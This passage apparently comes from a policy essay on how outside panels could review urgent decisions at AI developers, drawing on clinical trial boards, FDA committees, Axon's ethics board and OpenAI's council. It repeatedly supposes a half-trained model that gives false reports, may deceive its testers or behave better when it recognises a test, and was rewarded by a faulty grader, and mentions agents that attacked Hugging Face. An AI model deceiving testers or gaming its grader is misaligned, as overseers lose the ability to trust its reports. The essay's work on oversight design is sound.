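A split of 64 to 36 at the second look gives a z of 2.8, which is below the limit, so the board would normally let the trial continue. The board can depart from the limit, for instance if the drug seems to prevent deaths but causes strokes. Boards often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

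A developer could agree on similar limits with its panel before a training run starts. Suppose earlier models gave false reports in 1% of a standard set of test runs. The company could promise to pause and call the panel if a new model gives false reports in seven or more of 200 runs. If the true rate is still 1%, and the runs are independent, this will happen by chance about once in 230 tests. If the rate has risen to 5%, the model will reach the limit about 88% of the time. A company that repeats the test at many stages of training would need a stricter limit, for the same reason as the trial board. No such rule can help with misbehaviour that nobody thought to count, or with a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. But the company would not have to argue about whether seven false reports are a lot while some of the people involved want the run to continue.

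A monitoring board can also stop a company from misrepresenting its evidence, as one did with AstraZeneca in March 2021. On March 22 the company announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large trial, mostly in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases of illness recorded up to February 17. The trial's monitoring board had seen later data, in which the vaccine looked between 69% and 74% effective. The same day, the board wrote to the company and government health officials that the announcement might be misleading. Shortly after midnight, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the board's concern public. Within two days AstraZeneca released an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases.

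The correction was only three percentage points, and the public dispute over it arguably did more damage to trust in a good vaccine than the original figure did. A private call might have been enough. The board could object within hours only because it already had the newer data. If it had needed to request the data from AstraZeneca, the 79% figure would probably have gone uncorrected for weeks.

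AstraZeneca also paused trials of the same vaccine before asking for outside review. It stopped them worldwide on September 6, 2020, after a British participant developed an unexplained illness. Independent reviewers examined the case, and the British trial resumed six days later. American regulators did not let the US trial restart until October 23. A panel might give its advice in a week, but others who have to agree may need longer.

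### What has to be ready beforehand

The fast reviewers had much less to do once the urgent question arrived. The reactor committee takes two and a half months to advise. A panel that wants to advise in seven days needs the following in place.

Before anything goes wrong, members need signed contracts, company laptops they have logged into recently, and passes for the company's offices. The company should also agree in advance on what it will hand over after each type of event. After an incident involving agents, for example, it could provide every transcript that a simple, stated search turns up. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI first chose transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. A later search for any agent that had touched the main message board gave a far more complete picture, and the investigators could check how the search worked.

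Regular briefings give members something to compare an odd result with. A two-hour briefing each month on current models, recent tests and coming decisions would take each member 24 hours a year, or about three working days, and would save some of the first day of every review. Members would also get to know the researchers, who may talk more freely to someone they have met, though members can become too comfortable with the researchers.

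An up-to-date safety case saves panel members the most reading. In its review of the pilot report, METR complained that it was often unclear which evidence mattered most, and asked Anthropic to spell out which points would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. A developer should give its panel a few pages that state what it claims, what evidence supports each claim, and what result would make it stop. It should revise those pages whenever a model reaches a new stage of training. Members who know them can then go straight to the claim that new evidence threatens, which they couldn't do with a 186-page report that is four months old.

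Finally, enough members have to be free. Suppose advice needs a quorum of four of the six members, including at least two of the three who can read technical evidence, and each member has an 80% chance of being available in a given week. The panel would have a quorum about 85% of the time, so about one urgent review in seven could not start. Adding one deputy for the technical members and one for the others would raise the figure to about 97%, if the deputies attend the briefings and are just as likely to be free. Availability would be lower in August or during a big conference that all the technical members attend. Deputies need the same conflict-of-interest checks as everyone else.

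### A seven-day review

The timetable below is an illustration. It uses the invented case of the half-trained model and starts at nine o'clock on a Monday morning.

| Hours | Time | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Monday, 9 a.m. | The executive responsible sends one page with the decision, the deadline and the company's preferred course. The panel's secretary calls members and deputies. |
| 1–8 | Monday, until 5 p.m. | Members confirm that they are free and report any new ties. The company opens its file on the odd tests and lists what it has withheld. |
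| 8–12 | Monday evening | The chair decides who sits out and calls in deputies. |
| 12–24 | Monday night | Members sleep. |
| 24–27 | Tuesday morning | Researchers who disagree about the cause present their explanations separately and take questions. |
| 27–48 | Tuesday afternoon and night | Members read, and send written questions by 6 p.m. Staff answer by the next morning. |
| 48–72 | Wednesday | Two technical members study the training records at the company's offices. The others interview staff in private. |
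| 72–75 | Thursday morning | Members choose up to three quick checks that could change their advice. |
| 75–120 | Thursday noon to Saturday morning | Staff or outside testers run the checks. Members finish the interviews and read a random sample of records. |
| 120–144 | Saturday | The results and the company's signed answers arrive. Members settle their advice and draft it. |
| 144–148 | Sunday morning | The company corrects factual errors in the draft and nothing else. |
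| 148–152 | Sunday afternoon | The panel sends its final advice and explains it to management by phone. |
| 152–168 | Until Monday, 9 a.m. | Management decides. |

Each member would work about 40 hours that week, and those who couldn't put off their other jobs would be working for most of their waking time. The review could also easily take a hundred hours of company staff time if the panel interviews eight people for an hour each and the company assigns four researchers to answer questions and run checks.

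The checks on Thursday and Friday can't replace the month of experiments, but they could show whether the false reports disappear when the testers reword the instructions. If the reports persist, the panel has a better reason to recommend waiting for the experiments. The panel should pick only checks whose results would change its recommendation, because there will always be other interesting ones.

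The company gets four hours to correct the draft, whereas Anthropic had eight days for its check before the Opus 4.6 review came out. Four hours is enough because the advice is still private at this point, and redactions can wait for the public notice, which is due within 30 days.

Data will sometimes arrive late, as they did at OpenAI. The panel shouldn't extend the deadline automatically, because a company could then wear the panel down with slow answers or blame it for the delay afterwards. The panel should base its advice on the data it has and list what is missing. If the missing records are important, the advice may well be to wait for them.

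### When only 48 hours remain

Before accepting a shorter deadline, the chair should ask who set it and what the company would lose by moving it. The company can move a launch date in a marketing plan. Delaying a training run on rented computers may cost more, but the company can estimate how much. If the danger is already happening, the company should stop first, and the panel can then take its full week to advise on restarting.

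When a deadline is real, the panel has about four hours to gather a quorum, two for the briefing, 18 to read and sleep, eight for interviews and written answers, and eight to settle its advice. That leaves management eight hours to decide.

The panel would drop new experiments, the visit to study training records, and all but two interviews. One should be with the researcher who is most worried and the other with someone who thinks the worry is mistaken. The panel would cut its advice to a page. It should keep the declaration of new ties, which takes minutes. It should also keep the list of what the company has withheld, because members with so little time are unlikely to notice a gap themselves.

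The panel should also answer a smaller question than whether the model is safe, namely which of the company's options would be easiest to undo. It may be able to answer that in 48 hours, but it can't determine in that time whether the model is safe. After their first two days at OpenAI, three capable investigators with a great deal of computing power could draw no confident conclusions, and a panel is unlikely to do better. For the half-trained model, the easiest option to undo would usually be saving a copy and delaying the next stage or, if the company insists on continuing, training for a few days without using the result internally. Advice this hurried should expire after seven days, so that the company has to come back with better evidence instead of relying on the same advice for months.

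### Test calls

The panel should hold a test call every three months, at a time only the secretary knows, because something as simple as an old phone number for the chair could derail the timetable. Members and deputies have to reply, log in to their company laptops, open a practice file and say whether they could start work that day. The secretary records how long each step takes and whether the panel would have had a quorum within eight hours.

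The company should take the test too. The secretary could ask it for the current safety case and the records of one recent test, chosen at random. If the company takes three days to find them, only four days of a seven-day review are left for reviewing the evidence. Once a year, the test could run for a full 48 hours, using an old decision.

One successful call is weak evidence that the panel can reliably reach a quorum. Even if it does so in all four calls in a year, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 50%. Individual replies provide more evidence, because six members and four calls give 24 chances to observe a failure. If no member misses a call, each member's chance of responding is probably above 88%, provided that all six are about equally reliable and their failures are unrelated. A member who misses two calls in a row should swap places with a deputy.

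The secretary should hold some of the calls at inconvenient times, such as a Sunday evening or the last week of December, because urgent cases can arise then too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, made their breakthrough on a Saturday. Members will find these calls annoying, and a few may resign over them.

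## Turning members' views into advice

By the last days of an urgent review, panel members will have looked at different records and may have reached different conclusions, but management needs a single piece of advice. The panel's advice depends partly on how the company worded its question and on who speaks first.

### Wording the question

If the company asks whether the half-trained model is safe, members have to guess what it should be safe for and how sure they need to be. A better question would be "Does this evidence support training the model for two more weeks, with a copy saved and no use inside the company?" Members could answer yes even if they would never release the model.

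Members who agree about the evidence may still make different recommendations, because some require more confidence than others. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated these thresholds from votes on FDA drug committees. Patient representatives would vote for a drug if they thought a favourable answer was at least 49% likely to be correct, while consumer representatives required 67%. If both groups thought it was 60% likely, patient representatives would vote for the drug and consumer representatives against it. A panel should therefore ask each member for an estimate and a recommendation separately.

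The wording also determines what happens when the panel can't tell. When the evidence is thin, the answer to both "Does the evidence support continuing?" and "Does the evidence justify a pause?" is no, so a company that wants to continue will prefer the second question. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou give similar examples from the FDA in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. A careful doctor could answer yes both to questions about whether a company had adequately demonstrated a product's safety and to questions about whether the application raised safety concerns.

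The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) says questions should not be leading, should have few qualifiers and should avoid double negatives. Members can ask what a question means before the vote but not during it. A chair who wants a vote on a different question has to check with officials first. An AI developer's panel should have more freedom to vote on other questions, because the company that wrote the question also wants a particular answer. The panel could answer the company's question and then one that it thinks is better.

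### Facts that only one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student's description of A included only two of his good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of these groups still had all the facts between them and could have pieced together A's full profile by talking, but only 18% of the groups chose him.

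Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus explained it partly by people's tendency to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. The other reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of five members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

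Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned about two standard deviations more shared than unshared information. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information a group discussed affected the quality of its decision. A chair should therefore focus more on drawing out information nobody has mentioned than on preventing repetition.

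A panel in a critical window is likely to favour facts that all its members know over facts that only some know. Two members may have studied the training records while the others interviewed staff, and cleared members may have read a classified test. According to the textbook chapter *Shared Information Bias*, groups favour shared facts more strongly when they are short of time and when they must judge an ambiguous question. The bias is weaker when members care most about making the best possible decision, as one hopes panel members would.

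Groups seem to pool information better when some members know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a crime to solve. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were most likely to identify the culprit, but when the important clues were split between members, groups that included people who knew each other did better. This is one reason to prefer a standing panel to one that a company assembles for the occasion.

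Disagreement among members also helps. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer, while groups that started out divided did better. If a panel's members all agree at the start, the chair could ask one of them to argue the other side. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though they also had more personal conflict.

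### Voting in turn and voting together

Until 2007, members of FDA committees usually voted aloud, one after another, so later voters could hear the earlier votes. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chairman called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

In August 2007 the FDA's committees switched to simultaneous voting, usually with electronic buttons. Members then state their votes and explain them. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wants the public to know each expert's opinion.

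Newham and Midjord compared votes on 375 questions under the old system with votes on 438 under the new one. The share of unanimous results fell from 48% to 29%. The later questions may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that members had been copying each other. To account for this, Newham and Midjord built a model in which each member forms a private view of the evidence and some members also consider earlier votes. They fitted it to the exact order of the votes. About half the members were willing to let earlier votes sway them, and members would otherwise have cast about 9% of the votes taken in turn the other way. On a committee of 11, that is about one vote per question.

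Temporary members were more willing to follow others than regular members (55% against 38%). An AI developer's panel should expect the same of deputies who rarely attend. The model also suggests that voting one after another does the most damage when members' information is imprecise, as it would be for an odd result from a partly trained AI system.

Chan and Markou think copying explains less than half of the change. They studied transcripts of 563 meetings and found that after the switch, members addressed more questions to each other by name, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of subjects. Members who all vote at the same moment can't wait to hear the others' votes, so they have a reason to ask what the others think during the discussion. Chan and Markou attribute just over half of the fall in unanimity to these wider discussions, though they measured width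 only roughly, by how far apart in meaning the words in each transcript are.

They also checked what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. Of the drugs reviewed under the old system, 8.6% later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% under the new one. But problems with the newer drugs have had less time to emerge, and the difference was not statistically significant once Chan and Markou allowed for this. A second measure gave a clearer result. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning, the share that later had to carry it fell from 33% to 9%. All the committees switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Simultaneous voting probably improved the advice, but we don't know by how much.

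Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of who speaks first. An analysis of votes on heart devices, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. This doesn't fit well with the idea that late voters copy early ones, but the analysis left out unanimous votes, so it would have missed any in which all the later voters copied the first. A panel's chair can guard against both copying and the effect of speaking order by changing the order each time, letting deputies speak early, and speaking last themselves.

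### Two rounds of estimates

Structured elicitation is a family of methods for collecting experts' judgements without letting the loudest person dominate. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts make private estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's estimates and reasons, and revise their own. The newer IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion before experts revise their estimates.

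Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equal in two. But Delphi was not consistently more accurate than other structured methods, so the choice among them may not matter much. In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 people to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both.

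In the seven-day review, the panel could use these steps:

1. On Wednesday evening, before members discuss the evidence with each other, each one sends the secretary a lowest plausible estimate, a highest and a best guess. Each also lists the facts that mattered most and marks any that the others may not have seen.
2. On Thursday morning, the secretary circulates the estimates and lists without names. Members go through the facts that only one person listed before anyone argues for a conclusion. They then choose the quick checks that could change their estimates most.
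3. On Saturday, when the results are in, the members with the highest and lowest estimates explain them, and the others question both.
4. Each member privately sends a second estimate and a recommendation. The secretary reveals them all at once.
5. The chair drafts a statement with the range of estimates, the reasons and any dissent. Each member confirms that the draft represents his or her view correctly.

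One objection is that people who have written down a number will defend it. Experiments on hidden profiles suggest that almost half of groups would still fail if they shared every fact, because members judge new facts by how well they fit their first preference. Anonymity lets members change their minds without embarrassment, but they can still be stubborn in private. Members may instead drift towards the most confident speaker. The secretary should keep both sets of estimates. If the second set is much closer together and nobody can name a fact that changed their estimate, the advice should say so.

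### Five estimates with the same average

Suppose one of the six members has to sit out, and the other five estimate the chance that the half-trained model has learned to deceive its testers. The table shows the second estimates of two invented panels.

| Panel | Members' estimates | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 30%, 32%, 34%, 36%, 38% | 34% | 34% |
| Split | 10%, 10%, 10%, 65%, 75% | 34% | 10% |

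Waiting for the full experiments would delay the company by four weeks and show whether the model has learned to deceive. Suppose that if it has, continuing would do as much harm as losing 20 weeks. At a 34% probability of deception, continuing has an expected loss of 0.34 × 20 = 6.8 weeks. That is more than the four weeks lost by waiting, so a manager who saw only the average would wait, whichever panel had advised her.

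The split panel would give different advice if it took a vote. For the three members at 10%, continuing has an expected loss of only two weeks, so they would outvote the other two and the company would continue.

The manager can't learn from either summary why the panel disagrees. Suppose the two worried members have read the training records and believe the company trained this model with a faulty automatic grader that rewarded false reports. The other three believe the staff, who say they fixed the grader before the run began. An engineer could settle this in two days by comparing the grader's code with the logs.

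Suppose the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that the two members who read the records are right. If the check shows they are, the chance of deception is about 70%, and she should wait the four weeks. If it shows they are wrong, the chance is about 10%, and she should continue, with an expected loss of two weeks. Including 0.3 weeks for the check itself, the expected loss is 0.3 + (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 2) = 3.1 weeks, compared with 4 for waiting without a check and 6.8 for continuing at once. The 40% is just a head count, and the two members may deserve more trust because they read the records. But the check remains the best option for any figure between about 3% and 85%.

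The united panel has no such disagreement to settle, so the company should wait. The split panel's advice could read:

> The evidence does not yet support two more weeks of training. Three of us put the chance that the model has learned to deceive at 10%, and two put it at 65% and 75%. We disagree about whether the company used the faulty grader in this run. We recommend staying paused for two days and checking the logs. If the faulty grader was in use, all five of us advise waiting for the full experiments. If it was not, four of us would continue training, and one would still wait because some false reports persisted after the testers reworded the instructions.

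### Unanimity and dissent

Decision-makers may give unanimous advice extra weight. According to Chan and Markou, the FDA follows its committees 97.4% of the time when they are unanimous and 81.8% when they have only a majority. The gap may exist because unanimous cases are easier, but a panel that hides its disagreements could still make management too confident.

A good reason to press members to agree is that it keeps them talking. In the theoretical model of *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. United advice is also harder to ignore. If members are split, an executive who wants to continue can quote the one who agrees with her.

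But a panel with a deadline can't wait for everyone to agree. If it required unanimity, the most stubborn member could block the advice, or the chair could find wording vague enough for everyone to sign. It is better to record the dissent with its reasons, as the annexes of 1949 did. A vote count alone leaves those reasons out. The 17 to 4 vote on Pfizer's vaccine, for example, didn't show that some opponents were worried mainly about 16- and 17-year-olds. But if the panel gives only reasons, one member's opinion can take up as much of the page as four members'.

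Naming the dissenters lets management question them, but it may also change what members say. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, a theoretical paper that uses FDA committees as an example, considers members who care about both the committee's decision and whether they personally voted for the right option. In a large committee a single vote rarely changes the result, so members can protect their reputations with little effect on the decision. Each vote counts for more on a panel of five, but a member may still fear being remembered for approving a disaster. The panel could give the names to management and publish only the numbers and reasons, although people who know the members may guess who dissented.

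### When nobody learns who was right

Most of this evidence comes from students working on invented problems or doctors working on clinical trials. The researchers built a best answer into the student experiments. Reef forecasters eventually saw what happened to the reef, and a dangerous drug usually harms enough patients for someone to notice. A panel judging signs of deception may never find out whether it was right. If the company pauses and retrains the model, nobody sees what the original would have done. If the company continues and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been honest, or its deception may have gone unnoticed.

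The findings about discussion probably apply best to AI panels, because experts can forget to mention a fact or follow an earlier speaker whatever the subject. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because combining opinions works only if the individual opinions are fairly good. Newham and Midjord estimated that an FDA member's private view of a drug was wrong about 20% of the time. If five members err independently at that rate, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If each is wrong 40% of the time, which seems possible for ambiguous signs of misalignment, the majority is wrong about 32% of the time. Members who trust the same faulty test will do worse, and a second round of estimates may only bring them closer to the same mistake.

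The panel can at least test its judgement on smaller questions whose answers can be checked. Each member could estimate both the chance of deception and the chance that the model will give seven or more false reports in 200 reworded tests. After a few dozen predictions about tests, the secretary could check whether the things a member called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. A member who predicts test results badly probably deserves less weight on the question of deception, although skill at these predictions may not carry over to judging how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

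The company can keep the saved copy of a model it has abandoned and finish the month of experiments anyway. That would take some researchers' time and computing power, but the panel would sometimes learn whether its warning had been right.

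## When the company rejects the advice

A company can reject its panel's advice, as President Truman did when he went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Sometimes it will be right to do so, because the panel has misread the evidence or the company knows something the members don't. The best figures on how often expert advice is rejected come from the FDA and its advisory committees.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

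*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared the results of 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The FDA acted as the committee recommended in 78% of cases. In 62 of the 83 disagreements, it was stricter than its advisers, usually because it didn't approve a new product they had favoured. It was more lenient in the other 21.

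The FDA was much less likely to follow advice about safety measures, such as adding a warning to a drug or withdrawing it from sale. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reported that the agency departed from its committees' advice in 13 of 27 such cases. In 12 of them, it had not taken the recommended measure within a year.

Both results make sense if the FDA tends to leave things as they are. In almost nine out of ten disagreements, it held back from something its advisers wanted it to do. Inaction by a drug regulator keeps a new drug off the market, but a developer with the same habit would ignore warnings during a training run and go on training.

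Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA had followed 88% of 298 votes by late 2022. For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had acted accordingly after one year | FDA had acted accordingly by November 2022 |
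|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a committee later replaced with a second vote.)

After a year, the FDA had followed advice for and against approval about equally often. Later it approved most of the remaining drugs that committees had supported, but also a third of those they had opposed. Many of the late approvals may not have been rejections of the advice, because new evidence could have emerged in the meantime. But the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review that evidence. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review, takes this to mean that the agency was protecting its reputation. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA rarely went back to its advisers, but their study doesn't show why.

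Two of the cases resemble the choice between continuing a training run and waiting for the experiments. Committees advised the FDA to wait for trial results before deciding on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the agency approved both without waiting.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

The FDA follows 88% of its advisers' recommendations, but it might have made the same decisions without them. Daval and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the advice may convince the FDA, the advisers may predict what the FDA was already going to do, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the answer it wants.

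Some of the agreement is also chance. Committees supported 71% of the new drugs in the table's last column, and the FDA approved 78%. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). The actual rate is well above that, but this may be partly because the committee and the agency study the same trials, and committee members read the FDA staff's analysis before they vote.

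An agency can also keep its rate of agreement high by asking for advice less often. The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues mention the cost of preparing for meetings as one possible reason. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) summarises a more critical commentary on the figures by Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher. She thought the FDA seemed to be looking for reasons to approve drugs, and that this would be acceptable if the public wanted faster access to new treatments but worrying if it came from the drug industry's influence.

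Measuring a panel's influence requires knowing what the company would have done without it. The seven-day timetable makes this possible, because the executive responsible states the company's preferred course in the first hour. Suppose that in 20 reviews the panel agrees with the preferred course 17 times and objects three times, and the company accepts one of the objections. The company can truthfully announce that it followed the panel's advice in 18 of 20 cases, or 90%. But it changed its plan in only one of the three cases where the panel disagreed. The panel should publish both figures.

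### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It later reported that, in more complete data from one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial found no benefit.

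An FDA committee considered the evidence for an Alzheimer's drug on November 6, 2020. Ten of its 11 members voted against the drug and one was uncertain, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*. The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staff of two committees of the House of Representatives, describes what happened in between. In April 2021, a council of the FDA's own experts also reacted unfavourably to normal approval. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it would consider "accelerated approval" instead, which doesn't require a company to show that patients do better. The company has to show an effect on something reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the amount of amyloid in the brain. The FDA had never asked the advisory committee whether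 less amyloid would be enough, and it didn't reconvene it to ask.

The committee had also received poor briefing material. FDA officials and Biogen wrote the briefing document together, a practice the agency had previously used only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. In this case the FDA's own statisticians had doubts, and the House investigators concluded that the document did not adequately represent those doubts. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section. The FDA's internal review found no evidence that the agency's early contacts with Biogen were inappropriate, but agreed that a joint document had been a mistake.

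Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" and said some of the questions to the committee had seemed slanted towards approval. He is also one of Daval's co-authors, so that study's criticism of the FDA comes partly from someone who had already resigned over the approval. The FDA replied that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

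The decision brought Biogen little revenue. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) lists several large hospital systems that declined to offer the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for it only in approved studies. Biogen had hoped for peak revenue of as much as $18 billion a year but took in $3 million in 2021. *Biogen Walks Away From Aducanumab* (Meglio, 2024) reports that the company gave up the drug in January 2024, saying that it wanted the money for other Alzheimer's projects and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

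The FDA's bet on amyloid was defensible. Lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and received full approval in 2023. But Heidebrink and Paulson note that other drugs removed about as much amyloid without helping patients. The committee could have discussed that problem if the FDA had asked it to.

The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer. A panel might advise against releasing a model, and the company might then decide on a "limited preview" for 50,000 customers, which the panel never considered. The panel's terms should therefore require the company to ask again if it changes its plan or its main reason after receiving advice. The members will already know the evidence, so the 48-hour procedure should normally be long enough.

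Hospitals and insurers could also decide for themselves whether to provide or cover aducanumab, because the committee had met in public. When a developer decides to continue training a model, nobody outside the company has a similar chance to refuse.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. For several years the company often took its advice, keeping facial recognition off its body cameras and withdrawing a tool for collecting data from social media.

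In spring 2022, after more than a year of study, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also listed the controls a trial would need. They had begun to write a public report.

Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, less than ten days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed the plan. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*) that he had begged Smith to consult the members before announcing it, as the board's operating principles required.

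Nine members resigned on June 6, including Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published by the Policing Project at New York University, they wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected this time because the company had broken its promise to consult them. Axon paused the project the same day.

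Smith said he wanted to start a public conversation and regretted that the members had left before the company could answer their technical questions. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman responded by asking what the emergency was. By Axon's own best estimate, the drones were at least a couple of years away, so the company could have waited a week for its board without making anyone less safe.

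The resignations stopped the project faster than the vote had, but not permanently. By 2023 Axon was again describing armed drones as a long-term possibility, and it had bought a Belgian company that makes drones for security forces. Nine of the people most willing to object had left, and Axon had replaced the board with a less independent ethics council. An Axon executive vice president led the council, which had published no reports on the company's website.

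Members can therefore carry out a threat to resign only once, and its effect depends on publicity. People immediately understood why someone might quit over armed drones in schools. If four members of an AI developer's panel resigned over a half-trained model that nobody outside the company had heard of, and their contracts kept them from explaining why, the news coverage would probably last a day. The contract should at least allow a departing member to say that she resigned because the company rejected the panel's advice or failed to ask for it, and to name the general subject.

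### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. The members advise on matters such as how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, and OpenAI said at the start that it remained responsible for its decisions. Hours after the announcement, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, in a post that surprised even OpenAI's staff.

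OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", because some users had killed themselves after forming close bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council it planned to go ahead.

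The worry about minors had some basis. At one point OpenAI's age-estimation system misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given up to 12 million of them access. OpenAI answered that the system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company also planned to limit the feature to text.

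In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode. Its spokesperson said that other work was a higher priority and that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. It said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). As of late November 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have launched the feature.

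The council got the result it wanted, but its advice may not have been the cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that employees had also objected and that investors thought the feature would bring in too little money to justify the risk. The council's warning may have strengthened the employees' case, or OpenAI may have dropped the feature for commercial reasons. A written reply to the council would have helped explain the decision, but if OpenAI wrote one, it hasn't published it.

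### Four powers a panel might have

Axon's board and OpenAI's council could only advise. A company could also promise to explain why it rejects advice, to wait a few days when the panel objects, or to give the panel a veto.

**Advice only** is the fastest arrangement, since management can act as soon as it hears the panel. The company has little reason to hide evidence from people who can't stop it, and members can raise tentative worries without stopping a project. Management is also clearly responsible for what happens. But the company faces no penalty for ignoring the advice, and members who never learn why it was rejected may put less work into the next review.

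Under **comply or explain**, a company that rejects the panel's advice must write down its reasons and sign them, which adds perhaps an hour or two to the decision. British listed companies have had to explain any departure from a code of good governance to their shareholders since the early 1990s. Someone who has to write down a reason may notice that it isn't a good one, and a signature makes it harder to claim later that nobody decided. But explanations can turn into stock phrases, and people are more cautious in writing because they know that lawyers may read the exchange after an accident.

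**A short automatic delay** would stop the company from going ahead for, say, three days if at least four of the six panel members objected. The board would have to meet in that time. Britain's House of Lords has a similar power to delay most bills for about a year, but it can't block them. Three days would be long enough for a quick check, such as comparing the automatic grader's code with the logs, and for directors to hear the objection directly from the panel.

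The three-day delay would add little time overall. The hypothetical panel in the earlier calculation would object to 17.5% of plans (0.90 × 0.15 for false alarms plus 0.10 × 0.40 for correct warnings), so ten reviews a year would lead to about five days of delay in total. Members may object more readily because so little is at stake, which is good for candour but would increase that total. Management remains responsible because it still makes the final decision. Only the board should be able to waive the delay.

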